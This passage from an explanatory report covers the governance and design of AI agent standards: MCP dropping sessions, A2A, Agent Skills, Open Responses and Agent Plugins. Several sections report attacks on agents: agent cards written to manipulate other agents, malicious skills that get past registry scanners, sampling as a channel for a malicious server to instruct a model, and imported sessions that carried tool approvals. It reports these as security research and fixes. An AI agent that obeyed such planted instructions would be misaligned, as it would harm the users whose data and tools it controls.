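Hefner and Roth rejected the alternative of making the handshake optional because every client and server might then need two sets of code. Their original plan also included new operations to create and delete sessions. The Core Maintainers decided to remove sessions altogether, and in March 2026 Alexander wrote and sponsored the proposal to do so.

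Alexander answered four likely objections:

- **Servers might keep abandoned data.** Many servers already delete data after a period of inactivity, because clients don't end sessions reliably.
- **A model might forget or misremember an identifier.** Alexander argues that models already handle file paths and other identifiers reliably, but gives no error rates.
- **An identifier might leak through a conversation log.** The server should check the user's permission every time. If it has no login system, it should use identifiers that are hard to guess and expire.
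- **Removing sessions would break existing servers.** Alexander accepted this, but presented a survey suggesting that few servers depended on them.

The survey used a language model to classify 1,000 randomly selected open-source MCP servers.

| How the server used session IDs | Share | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all in its own code | 90.0% | None |
| Standard code for routing messages | 3.5% | An updated SDK removes it |
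| Only in the connection settings | 2.8% | Delete one setting |
| To store application data | 2.5% | Use explicit identifiers |
| To route requests through a gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| To link login data to a session | 0.5% | Use another identifier |

Only 3.7% of the servers (2.5% + 0.7% + 0.5%) needed more than routine changes. But the survey gave a little-used hobby project the same weight as a server with thousands of customers, and it excluded companies' private code. The share of users affected could therefore be much higher or lower.

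#### What broke and who had to adapt

Alexander proposed removing sessions from the new version outright, with no transition period. Existing servers could keep working after 28 July by using the older version. A client that supports both versions can try the new one first and fall back to the old handshake if the server rejects it. A client that supports only the new version can't use an older server.

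SDK maintainers and developers whose servers relied on sessions had the most work to do. The protocol's maintainers froze the text of the release candidate on 21 May and gave SDK teams about ten weeks to test it. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new version on release day. Some gateways had started a separate program for each session, and their developers needed a new way to match requests to programs. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that advertising technology companies had to rebuild their agent servers.

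AWS, which had contributed a feature for long-running work called Tasks, was also affected. Tasks had been an experimental part of MCP since November 2025, but the maintainers redesigned it and made it an extension, so anyone using the old version had to change their code.

The revision also removed a client's ability to resume a broken connection. If the connection fails before a result arrives, the client must send the request again. If the shop's supplier has already created the ticket, the agent could create a second one unless the server recognises the repeated request. Hefner and Roth direct developers to Tasks for work that must survive a lost connection.

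Companies that run large numbers of remote servers gained the most. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare praised the release, and AWS and Cloudflare supported it from the first day. Google's Van Gent sponsored the proposal for a stateless protocol, which shows that a Core Maintainer from outside Anthropic can help bring about a major change. Because Soria Parra supported the change, the revision doesn't show what happens when the Lead Maintainers disagree.

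### The deprecation policy

Before the July revision, the maintainers had no consistent way to retire features. They added a method of grouping messages in March 2025 and removed it in June without a transition period. They "deprecated" another feature, meaning that developers should stop using it, but set no removal date.

*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) proposed a common procedure for removing features. A feature must normally remain available for at least 12 months after the version that first marks it as deprecated. The Core Maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if there is no other fix and either attackers are exploiting the feature or someone has published a security warning about it. Developers can check a public list to see what they need to replace. The Lead Maintainers can veto decisions under the policy.

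The policy came from complaints on both sides. Some developers wanted to know when old features would disappear. At a maintainers' meeting in New York in March 2026, companies with large MCP products complained about having to support old versions indefinitely, which they called "corrosive tech debt".

Roots, logging and sampling were the first features to go through the full procedure. Roots specify which folders a server should use, logging sends a server's activity records to the client, and sampling lets a server request text from the client's model. The maintainers judged that too few products used these features to justify the work of supporting them.

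Removing sampling will affect control over agents. A client that implements sampling correctly lets the user approve the server's request to the model. The maintainers now advise server developers to send requests directly to a model provider instead. The user's client can't show those requests to the user or choose which model answers them. But the removal also takes away one way for a malicious server to send instructions to the user's model or extract private data through it.

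The Core Maintainers can remove these features only from a version released on or after 28 July 2027. The project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, sets a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so that version must still include them. Luca Chang of AWS has joined the two Lead Maintainers as a release manager for that version, which gives someone outside Anthropic a role in planning it.

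### Who runs the registry

The project launched a preview of the official MCP Registry on 8 September 2025, three months before the donation. Developers list a server by submitting a description in a standard format and proving they own the server's name, for example by logging in to GitHub or showing control of a web domain. The registry stores the description but not the server's code.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok lead the working group that runs the registry. Its other two members work for TeamSpark and Ravenmail. Former members from Anthropic and GitHub have emeritus status. The registry's daily management therefore depends less on the large AI companies than the specification's does.

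The group's leaders can set priorities by themselves, and the members agree on technical designs. The group needs the Core Maintainers' approval to change the specification or expand the registry's responsibilities, so it remains under the same hierarchy as the rest of MCP.

The working group has limited control over which servers agents use. It can remove entries that break its rules, such as those with spam or malicious code, and relies partly on users to report them. Its charter rules out ranking servers or choosing between them for clients. A domain check can show who published an entry, but not whether the server is safe.

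The project expects other companies to copy the registry's data into their own catalogues and add reviews, rankings or restrictions. A business might create a private catalogue that lists only the servers its employees may use. Client makers can also keep their own catalogues, as Anthropic does with its directory for Claude. The shop's supplier can make its server easier to find by listing it in the official registry, but each client's maker still decides whether to recommend it.

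## Agent2Agent and the merging of rival protocols

An agent using MCP can call another company's tools but stays in charge of the task, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets it hand over a whole task to another company's agent. Google launched A2A in April 2025, a month after IBM and Cisco each released competing projects.

### One delegated task

Suppose the company behind the online shop's address-lookup service has its own agent for investigating faults. To make the agent available, the company publishes an agent card:

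```json
{
  "name": "Address Support Agent",
  "description": "Investigates faults in the address-lookup service.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agent.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
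  "skills": [{
    "id": "diagnose-fault",
    "name": "Diagnose a fault",
    "description": "Finds out why an address lookup fails.",
    "tags": ["faults", "postcodes"]
  }]
}
```

The shop's client looks for the card at a fixed path on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also get cards from a registry or from its own settings. The shop's agent reads the card's list of skills to decide whether to send the supplier work. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) describes the examples that a skill can include as "closer to product copy than to documentation". The supplier can keep some skills off the public card and show them only to clients that have logged in.

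The client chooses the first connection method on the card that it supports, then sends a message in ordinary language explaining that the service rejects valid postcodes. The supplier's agent creates a task with its own ID. From then on, the task's state tells the shop's agent how the work is going:

| State | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the report |
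| Working | It is investigating |
| Input required | It needs more information, such as some of the rejected postcodes |
| Authentication required | The shop has to log in before the work can continue |
| Completed | The investigation succeeded |
| Failed | The investigation ended with an error |
| Cancelled | The shop withdrew its request in time |
| Rejected | The supplier's agent decided not to investigate |

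A ninth state covers tasks whose condition is unknown. If the supplier's agent needs examples, the shop's agent sends them with the same task ID and the work resumes. The supplier's agent returns its findings as an "artifact", A2A's term for the output of a task. After a task ends, the shop's agent can't send more messages about it and has to start a new task.

By default, the client waits until the task ends or pauses. For a long investigation, it can check back periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier's agent a web address for notifications.

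The shop's agent never learns which model, tools or memory the supplier's agent uses, or how it planned the investigation. The supplier's agent sees only what the shop's agent sends. The Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution". It lets companies cooperate without exposing their products, but the shop can't use A2A to check how the supplier's agent reached its answer or what else it did with the postcodes.

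### Delegating work and calling a tool

When the shop's agent calls the `create_ticket` tool through MCP, it fills in arguments that the supplier has defined and gets a result. With A2A, it describes a problem to the supplier's agent, which chooses the steps and can ask questions along the way or refuse the work. Both protocols hide the supplier's code, but an MCP server has to list the operations it offers, while an A2A agent can describe its abilities in general terms.

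One job can involve both MCP and A2A. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that checks stock through MCP and then uses A2A to get prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents.

The two protocols also overlap, because a developer can wrap an entire agent in an MCP tool that accepts a request in plain language. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) built the same multi-agent system with each protocol. In the MCP version, the user's client called one agent as a tool and passed it a prompt. According to the study, a more elaborate MCP design was possible but would have required custom code to manage conversations and match replies to requests.

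MCP has since moved closer to A2A. Its servers can return a question before finishing a call, and its Tasks extension supports long-running work. Similarly, an A2A agent can answer a simple request with a single message without creating a task, much like a tool call. A2A's built-in support is most useful when the work takes a long time or the two agents need several exchanges to agree on what to do.

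### From Google to the AAIF

Google owned A2A for a few months. On 23 June 2025, the Linux Foundation (2025) announced that it had formed a project to host the protocol, with AWS, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding companies. Google said neutral governance would keep A2A "vendor-agnostic and community-driven". The first stable version, 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026.

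The move to the AAIF on 17 August 2026 was therefore a transfer within the Linux Foundation. No company gave up a trademark or a repository that day, whereas Anthropic had done so with MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* quotes the AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, on why the projects were brought together: "Companies don't want just one protocol; they want the whole stack to be open."

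### What happened to the rivals

IBM Research launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 to connect agents on BeeAI, its open-source agent platform. It donated BeeAI and ACP to the Linux Foundation the same month. In August, IBM and Google announced that ACP would merge into A2A.

In practice, the merger ended ACP's separate development. Blair and Segal (2025) wrote in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that the ACP team would wind down its work and contribute to A2A instead. The owner made ACP's code repository read-only on 27 August, two days before the announcement, according to the page for i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*. BeeAI switched to A2A, and IBM provided a migration guide and software adapters for existing users. The team also filed its first requests to add ACP features to A2A. Kate Blair, who had led ACP's development, joined A2A's steering committee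 for IBM.

Cisco's project, AGNTCY, survived because it covers more than messages between agents. It also includes software for finding agents, verifying their identities and monitoring their work. Outshift, Cisco's incubation division, launched AGNTCY in March 2025 with the AI companies LangChain and Galileo, and Cisco donated it to the Linux Foundation in July. The Linux Foundation (2025) listed Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat as the project's other formative members.

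The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* (2025) predicted that the Linux Foundation would support both AGNTCY and A2A instead of merging them. That is largely what happened, except where the two projects did the same job. AGNTCY had proposed its own way for agents to communicate, the Agent Connect Protocol, also abbreviated to ACP. AGNTCY's current home page, *Building the Internet of Agents (IoA)*, doesn't mention that protocol, and the project's tool for connecting coding agents uses A2A. In 2026 AGNTCY also published posts on sending A2A messages over SLIM, its own secure messaging system, and on combining A2A with its identity software.

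Outshift says AGNTCY became part of the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but the foundation does not include it among its ten projects. AGNTCY still has a separate steering committee, with one seat each for Cisco, Dell, Google, Oracle and Red Hat.

Some duplication remains between AGNTCY and A2A. AGNTCY runs a directory of agents, and A2A's plans include bringing together separate efforts to build registries, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The projects have at least one direct link in Cisco's Luca Muscariello, who worked on AGNTCY from the beginning and sits on A2A's steering committee.

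### Eight companies with one vote each

A2A's Technical Steering Committee controls the protocol's technical direction. A March 2026 copy of the project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives one seat each to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints an employee and can replace that person at any time. The AAIF's announcement of the August move doesn't mention any change to these seats.

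The committee tries to reach consensus before it votes. At a meeting, at least half of the members must be present and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can approve a change if only four attend. An electronic vote needs a majority of the whole committee, or five companies. Some decisions have separate rules, but the document doesn't give Google or anyone else a general veto.

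The same meeting rules apply when someone wants to make an experimental extension official. The Agent2Agent project's *Extension and Binding Governance* also requires the extension to have a production-quality implementation, committed maintainers, and evidence of community adoption or interest.

If Todd Segal, Google's representative on the A2A committee, left for Microsoft, Google would choose a replacement, whereas MCP's maintainers keep their posts when they change employers. A2A's system makes it clearer whose interests each member represents and, unlike MCP's, limits each company to one vote.

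Company seats on the A2A committee are harder for outsiders to win. An engineer can become a maintainer if the committee approves, but can't earn a committee vote through good work. IBM gained its seat when it merged ACP into A2A. Anthropic and OpenAI have no seats, although their models run many of the agents that might use the protocol.

This arrangement was meant to be temporary. The governance document calls it the "startup phase" and requires the committee to choose a permanent system, which takes effect 18 months after the project began unless the committee picks another date. Counting from the June 2025 announcement, the default date is in late December 2026. The committee could introduce elections, but the companies that now hold the seats will decide whether to give them up.

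### Who actually uses A2A

The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. But *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* points out that a company can support a protocol without using it much in production. The Linux Foundation also reported production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT, but didn't name the companies or say how many tasks their agents exchanged. *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* concludes that A2A is alive but useful for a narrower range of work than its publicity suggests.

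The most specific examples come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand an app's agent a long-running job or ask it for recommendations. Tencent is connecting WeChat to Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. These uses could reach very many people, but the AAIF gives no usage figures. It also cites cloud services from Google, Microsoft and AWS that can run A2A agents, but doesn't say how many of their customers have adopted the protocol.

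A2A appears to be much less common than MCP. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed supported MCP and six supported A2A. All six were platforms for businesses.

Downloads suggest a similar gap. According to pepy.tech's *a2a-sdk*, developers and automated systems downloaded A2A's Python library 14.7 million times over 30 days in summer 2026. MCP's libraries had more than 400 million downloads a month, though that figure covers several programming languages.

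Interest from newcomers may be slowing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, but also 6,198 GitHub stars, down 70% from the previous year. That figure probably counts only the stars gained in the past year, since Ghumare puts the repository's total at about 25,000.

The public network of agents that A2A was designed to make possible barely exists. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Such a search can't find agents on private company networks, or cards that companies share only through registries or direct agreements. Most use of A2A is therefore probably inside companies or between partners that already know each other, where agents have little need to find unfamiliar agents.

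### One design or several

The main argument for merging is the same as for having a common protocol. If half of all suppliers used ACP and half used A2A, the shop would need to support both to reach them all. The merger also let IBM's and Google's engineers stop solving the same problems separately.

A rival protocol gives developers an alternative if the main design turns out badly. IBM and Google merged their protocols, ACP and A2A, when ACP was five months old, before developers had much experience with either. Blair and Segal's announcement didn't compare the two designs or explain why A2A was the better one to keep. Reviving ACP from its open-source code would help little now because almost no other agents use it.

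Version 1.0 showed the drawback of depending on a single design. It changed so many names and message formats that, according to Ghumare, almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. An agent that supports only version 1.0 rejects clients that use the previous version, 0.3, though an agent can offer both versions on its card. Developers who disliked the changes had no comparable protocol to switch to. Many were slow to move. In the quarter that pepy.tech measured, a 0.3 release was still the most downloaded version of the Python library, with 31.3% of downloads.

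A common card format also means that the same attack could work against many agents, although the same defence could protect many of them too. A dishonest company can write a card that exaggerates its agent's abilities or contains text meant to make other agents choose it. Version 1.0 supports signed cards, but a signature can confirm only who published a card and that nobody has altered it, not that its claims are true. *We Have All the Cards* identifies ten kinds of manipulation and introduces SECCARD, a system that checks cards before an agent uses them. In tests that planted attacks in real cards, the best model for judging the text caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards.

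A2A allows competition over how messages are sent. Its specification defines cards and tasks separately from the methods for sending them, and developers can add new methods. AGNTCY can therefore offer SLIM as another way to carry A2A messages without defining a new kind of task.

Developers can also use MCP instead of A2A by wrapping agents as tools. The two protocols still compete after the move to the AAIF because different people control their specifications. The AAIF's announcement describes its whole stack as "governed in the same way and in the same place", but the protocols are governed in different ways within the same foundation. If the A2A committee neglected long-running work, for example, MCP's maintainers could improve their Tasks extension without the committee's permission.

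The ACP merger probably caused developers little trouble, because few products depended on either protocol and IBM helped its users switch. Replacing A2A would be harder today, because a new rival would have to persuade Huawei, the app makers connected to its assistant and the large cloud companies to support a second protocol.

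## Agent Skills and Open Responses, formats modelled on one company's product

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic donated Agent Skills, a format for reusable procedures, to the AAIF, and OpenAI donated Open Responses, a format for requests to models and the models' replies. Each format grew out of a single company's product, unlike the common protocol that IBM and Google created by merging two. Other companies were already building on both formats before the donations.

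### A skill, from folder to prompt

A skill is a folder that contains a `SKILL.md` file. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to start with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The instructions follow in Markdown, in any structure. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

The online shop could turn its procedure for reporting faults to suppliers into a skill:

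```text
report-supplier-fault/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/remove-names.py
└── references/suppliers.md
```

Its `SKILL.md` might contain:

```markdown
---
name: report-supplier-fault
description: Reports a fault to a supplier. Use when an outside
  service fails or returns wrong results.
---
1. Reproduce the fault and save three examples.
2. Run `scripts/remove-names.py` to remove customers' details.
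3. Find the supplier's ticket system in `references/suppliers.md`.
4. Create the ticket and give the user its number.
```

When the client starts, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. For Claude, this is the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. When the developer reports the postcode fault, the model can match it to this description and request the file. The client then adds the instructions to the prompt. The model requests the script and the supplier list only when it reaches those steps. The script's code need not enter the prompt, because the client can run it and return the output.

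If the description is vague, the model may never open the instructions. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." Codex's prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces, tells the model to treat the description as the "primary trigger signal".

### What loading on demand saves

The specification puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the instructions. Suppose the shop has 40 skills, each with 100 tokens for the name and description, 3,000 for instructions and 5,000 for reference material, and the current task needs one skill.

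| Text in the prompt | Everything loaded at the start | Loaded on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | 4,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Instructions | 120,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Reference material | 200,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| Total | 324,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |

Loading on demand cuts the total by 96%. The saving recurs because the client resends the prompt with every tool call. An AGENTS.md file, by contrast, takes up space even when the task doesn't need it.

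The method saves nothing if a team has one skill and uses it for every task. If a company installed 1,000 skills, the descriptions alone would take up about 100,000 tokens before any work began.

### A small format that spread quickly

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code and launched them in October 2025. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), outside developers had written software to load them in Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. OpenAI was adding them to Codex and ChatGPT by mid-December, around the time Anthropic published the format as an open standard.

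More than 70 agent platforms now support skills. Anthropic also reports that people have published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. In *Agent Skills*, the AAIF's announcement of the donation, Jones attributes the last two figures to one registry, skills.sh. They exclude skills that companies keep private, and an agent may never have used an installed skill.

The format is easy to support partly because it specifies so little. Willison called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". martinp7r's *Frontmatter Compatibility* documents fields that some clients have added to the top of `SKILL.md` and that other clients silently ignore. One optional field in the standard, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the agent may run without asking for approval. According to the specification, the field is experimental and support for it varies, so the same skill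 could trigger an approval request in one client but not in another.

### Whether skills improve results

Tests of AGENTS.md files found no reliable improvement in agents' success. The evidence for skills is better, though much of it comes from a single set of tests, *SkillsBench* (2026). It covers 87 tasks, with three attempts each, and uses programs to check the outcomes. It compares agents' results with no skill, with a skill that people prepared, and with one that the agent wrote for itself. Prepared skills raised the pass rate for most combinations of task and model but lowered it for a few. On some tasks, every model failed even with a skill.

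*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports that, on the same benchmark, focused skills of moderate length raised the success rate by 18.8 percentage points, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 27.7% of tasks with skills, more than the 22.0% that the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed without them. Both models are about a year old, and a newer model may already have the knowledge a skill would supply.

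These gains probably overstate what a typical user gets, because the researchers supplied skills that suited the tasks. In everyday use the agent has to pick the right skill from a collection or realise that none applies. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) ran paired tests on *SkillsBench* and two other benchmarks, but it also gave the agent the relevant skills rather than testing whether it could find them. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) argues that measuring only final success doesn't show whether an agent failed because it chose the wrong skill, misread it, or followed a procedure that didn't fit the task.

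*SkillBuffBench* (2026) was designed to measure how much of the benefit remains when the agent chooses skills from an installed library. It also varies the client and the model, whose effects tests of AGENTS.md have rarely separated. But it has only four tasks, with three attempts under each set of conditions, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about skills in general.

### Harmful shared skills

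A skill from a stranger can contain instructions for the model and code for the client to run. Three research groups searched public registries for skills that abuse this, and reported their results in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026).

| Study | Skills collected | Malicious skills found | Share |
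|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 with concealed intent | 0.06% |

The shares don't show a trend, because the groups searched different registries with different methods. The count of 82 leaves out skills whose behaviour was openly stated. These can still be dangerous, since a harmless-looking skill can include instructions for the agent to download one. All three counts depend on what the detection software flagged, so the true numbers could be higher.

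A single actor was behind 54.1% of the activity in the first study and used templates to impersonate well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Checks on uploads don't reliably keep malicious skills out. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills in three registries that say they screen for them. In July, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), an attack called SkillCloak got malicious skills past every scanner its creators tested.

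Carelessly written skills are far more common than malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and reported high-severity security findings in 5.2%. These percentages don't measure how many people are at risk, because a registry lists each skill once, no matter how many people use it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore sampled 6,309 listings from the middle of the popularity range, leaving out the least popular because skills that nobody installs put no one at risk.

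The format itself offers little protection. It has no signature field, and the skill's author fills in `allowed-tools`, so a client can't safely rely on that field any more than on MCP's tool labels. As part of the project's first roadmap, Anthropic proposed security guidance for people who write and install skills, but gave no date for it.

### Agent Plugins 1.0

The shop's fault-reporting skill is of little use without the supplier's MCP server, which creates the ticket. Clients have had their own ways of packaging the two together, so an author might need a separate version for each client. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, defines a common package:

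```text
supplier-faults/
├── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── report-supplier-fault/
│       └── SKILL.md
├── mcp.json
└── com.example.client/
```

The `plugin.json` file needs only the package's name and the version of the specification. Clients look for skills in `skills/` and for MCP connection settings in `mcp.json`. Another folder holds extras for one client, which the others ignore. If one component is invalid, the client can still load the rest.

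Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the format leaves each client to handle installation, set permissions and check publishers. Two clients can therefore load the same package and give it different permissions.

Vercel, a web hosting company, started Agent Plugins, according to its *Introducing Agent Plugins*. It developed version 1.0 with Amazon, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and the maker of Cursor. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that Google joined the steering committee on publication day. Anthropic took no part, although it had created both formats that go inside a plugin. Agent Plugins is not an AAIF project, but its specification refers to the Agent Skills format, so that format's maintainers can change what a plugin may contain.

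Anthropic has backed a different route, in which skills arrive through an MCP server along with its tools. *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a public test of this in November 2026. The shop's supplier could then provide both the ticket tool and the instructions for using it. Kirschner considers the two approaches complementary because one delivers skills over a connection and the other in a package. For now, authors still do some work twice. For example, Apache Magpie, an open-source collection of skills, ships its plugins with two kinds of manifest because, as of August, no single kind worked in every client.

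### How Open Responses works

Open Responses covers the link between a client and the company that runs the model. The client sends a request that names a model, lists the available tools and contains the conversation so far. Under Open Responses' *Specification*, that conversation is a series of "items", such as a message, a tool call or a tool's result. If the model wants to search the shop's code, the server returns an item like this:

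```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "id": "fc_17",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "search_code",
  "arguments": "{\"text\": \"postcode\"}",
  "status": "completed"
}
```

The client runs the search and sends back a `function_call_output` item with the same `call_id`, which connects the result to the call.

A server can stream a long reply, sending it in pieces as a numbered series of events. One event announces a new item, others each add a few words to it, and a final event marks the response as complete. Every provider uses the same event names and order, so a client can use the same code to display any model's reply as it arrives.

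A client can also use `allowed_tools` to show the model every tool but permit only some of them for the current request. The server must block calls to the others. This is a stronger limit than a line in AGENTS.md, but the client relies on the provider's server to enforce it.

### Moving to another provider

A developer whose program uses only the common format can switch providers by changing the server's address, the access key and the model's name. The messages, tool descriptions and code for handling streams can stay as they are. Other parts of the work may not move:

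| Feature | What happens after a switch |
|---|---|
| Tools that the provider runs itself, such as web search | The new provider may have no equivalent, or one with a different format |
| A conversation stored on the old provider's servers | The client has to send the history again in full |
| Encrypted reasoning | The new provider can't be expected to read it, because each provider chooses its own encryption |
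| Extra fields that one provider has added | Other servers may ignore or reject them |

Providers must put their own name in front of any new item type, as in `openai:web_search_call`. The specification advises developers to treat a whole conversation that contains such an item as specific to that provider.

Switching providers could break a program that monitors an agent's reasoning, even if the agent keeps working. The specification lets a provider return the model's full reasoning, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing at all, so a program that relies on full reasoning from one provider may not get it from another. The new model may also behave differently when given identical messages.

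### Did Simon Willison get his wish?

On the day the AAIF launched, Willison (2025) said he most wanted from it a community-managed specification of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, "or a close equivalent", with a suite of compliance tests. Open Responses appeared five weeks later, and Willison (2026) welcomed it as the standard he had most wanted for language models. He had hoped it would be based on Chat Completions, because so many products already copied that API, but he accepted that the newer Responses API suited models that produce reasoning.

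The test suite meets half of Willison's request. Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* lists 17 tests. Ten run in a web browser and check such things as a simple reply, a tool call, an image and a streamed response. The other seven run from the command line and cover WebSockets, which keep one connection open for several requests. All 17 tests are for servers. Willison also wanted tests for clients, so that he could check a client library he planned to write, but the suite still has none.

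The server tests have gaps too. None of them tests `allowed_tools`, although the specification treats that rule as a firm limit on what an agent can do. A provider could pass the whole suite and still let the model call a tool that the client had ruled out.

### Who controls the repositories

Anthropic donated the Agent Skills name, logo, GitHub organisation and website domain. The specification has been in a repository called `agentskills/agentskills` since December 2025. Despite the neutral name, Anthropic still controlled the GitHub organisation ten months later, when it made the donation. In the announcement, Jones directs contributors to the same repository, so developers don't have to switch repositories.

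Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the format as individuals. The Lead Maintainers are Mahesh Murag and Soria Parra, the Anthropic engineer who also leads MCP. Jones describes a steering committee drawn from several companies, but neither announcement explains whether the Lead Maintainers can overrule it, as they can in MCP. The format had no version number when it was transferred. Until the maintainers publish numbered releases and a procedure for proposals, both of which are on the roadmap, outsiders will find it hard to tell what has changed and who approved it.

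Open Responses has clearer rules. Its repository has had its own GitHub organisation, `openresponses`, since January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), adopted the day before the donation, gives the trademarks to LF Projects and the GitHub accounts and domains to the project. Each maintainer has one vote on the steering committee, nobody has a veto, and a majority can appoint or remove maintainers.

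The charter doesn't limit how many maintainers can work for the same company. If two-thirds of them worked for OpenAI, those maintainers could amend the charter, and only LF Projects could stop them. The charter describes the project's mission as a specification "built on the OpenAI Responses API". Maintainers who wanted to start from a different design would probably have to amend that sentence first.

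### The advantage of supplying the template

When a company's own design becomes the standard, its product needs few changes and its competitors have to adapt. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* makes this point about Open Responses, noting that Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a different interface and would have to move towards OpenAI's. The Open Responses website names 12 backers, including OpenAI, AWS, Nvidia and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic or Google.

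Developers can still reach those companies' models through a service that translates between formats. Willison expected that OpenRouter, one of the backers, would by itself make Open Responses usable with almost every existing model. But translation works best for features that both sides share. For example, the common format includes OpenAI's method of continuing a stored conversation. A competitor with a different method would have to offer it as an extension, which other servers needn't support.

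OpenAI had much of this advantage before it donated anything. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (October 2025), a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, called the Responses API "a de facto standard". The donation lets competitors propose changes to a design they were already under pressure to follow. They still have to persuade the maintainers, and OpenAI can add features to its own product without waiting for anyone.

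Anthropic's advantage with skills is smaller, because a competitor has much less to build. Any client that can read files can load a skill, and OpenAI added support within about two months. The format retains traces of the original product, such as a sample compatibility note that reads "Designed for Claude Code (or similar products)", but they don't require other companies to redesign anything.

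The argument for starting from an existing product is that people already know it. A committee could have designed a more neutral format, but developers would have had to learn it and providers would have had to build it from nothing. Rituraj Pramanik, a commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026), called an open standard on top of OpenAI's API "slightly ironic, but practical", because fragmentation was the greater danger. Skills spread quickly, which supports this argument, though their simplicity may have mattered as much as their familiarity.

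Donors can also point out that a common format makes it easier for their own customers to leave. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid proprietary lock-in, according to LeMagIT's *Anthropic confie la recette des skills à l’Agentic AI Foundation (Linux Foundation)* (2026). The argument is convincing for skills, because a skill is an ordinary folder that a team can move to a new client without relying on the old one. Engineers at Block share hundreds of skills and use them with goose, Codex, Claude and Amp.

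It is less convincing for Open Responses, because most of the features that tie a customer to a provider are outside the common format. A business that runs its own tools and keeps its own conversation records can leave OpenAI fairly easily, but one that relies on OpenAI's web search and stored conversations would have to replace both, even if it had adopted the standard.

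## Donated software that runs agents and limits what they reach

Five of the AAIF's ten projects are software that a company can install: the agent goose, the gateways agentgateway and Agent Router, OpenSandbox and OpenEnv. Agent Skills and Open Responses, by contrast, are written formats that other companies have to build into their products.

### How software differs from a specification

A change to goose's code reaches everyone who installs the next version, whereas a change to the MCP specification reaches users only after client makers update their products. Releasebot's *goose Release Notes* (2026) describes one such change to goose from 26 November. A saved session that a user imported into goose could carry approvals that made goose run tools as soon as the session loaded. The maintainers made goose discard those approvals without needing any other company's agreement, but the fix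 didn't help people who use other agents.

The right to fork is also more useful for software, because a modified copy of goose can still use the same models and MCP servers. Jain's *Beyond Single-User Bots* describes custom distributions of goose that organisations can build for their own needs. Goose had eight feature releases between 8 October and 25 November 2026, so a company with its own version has to keep merging upstream fixes or do without them.

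### How goose runs a task

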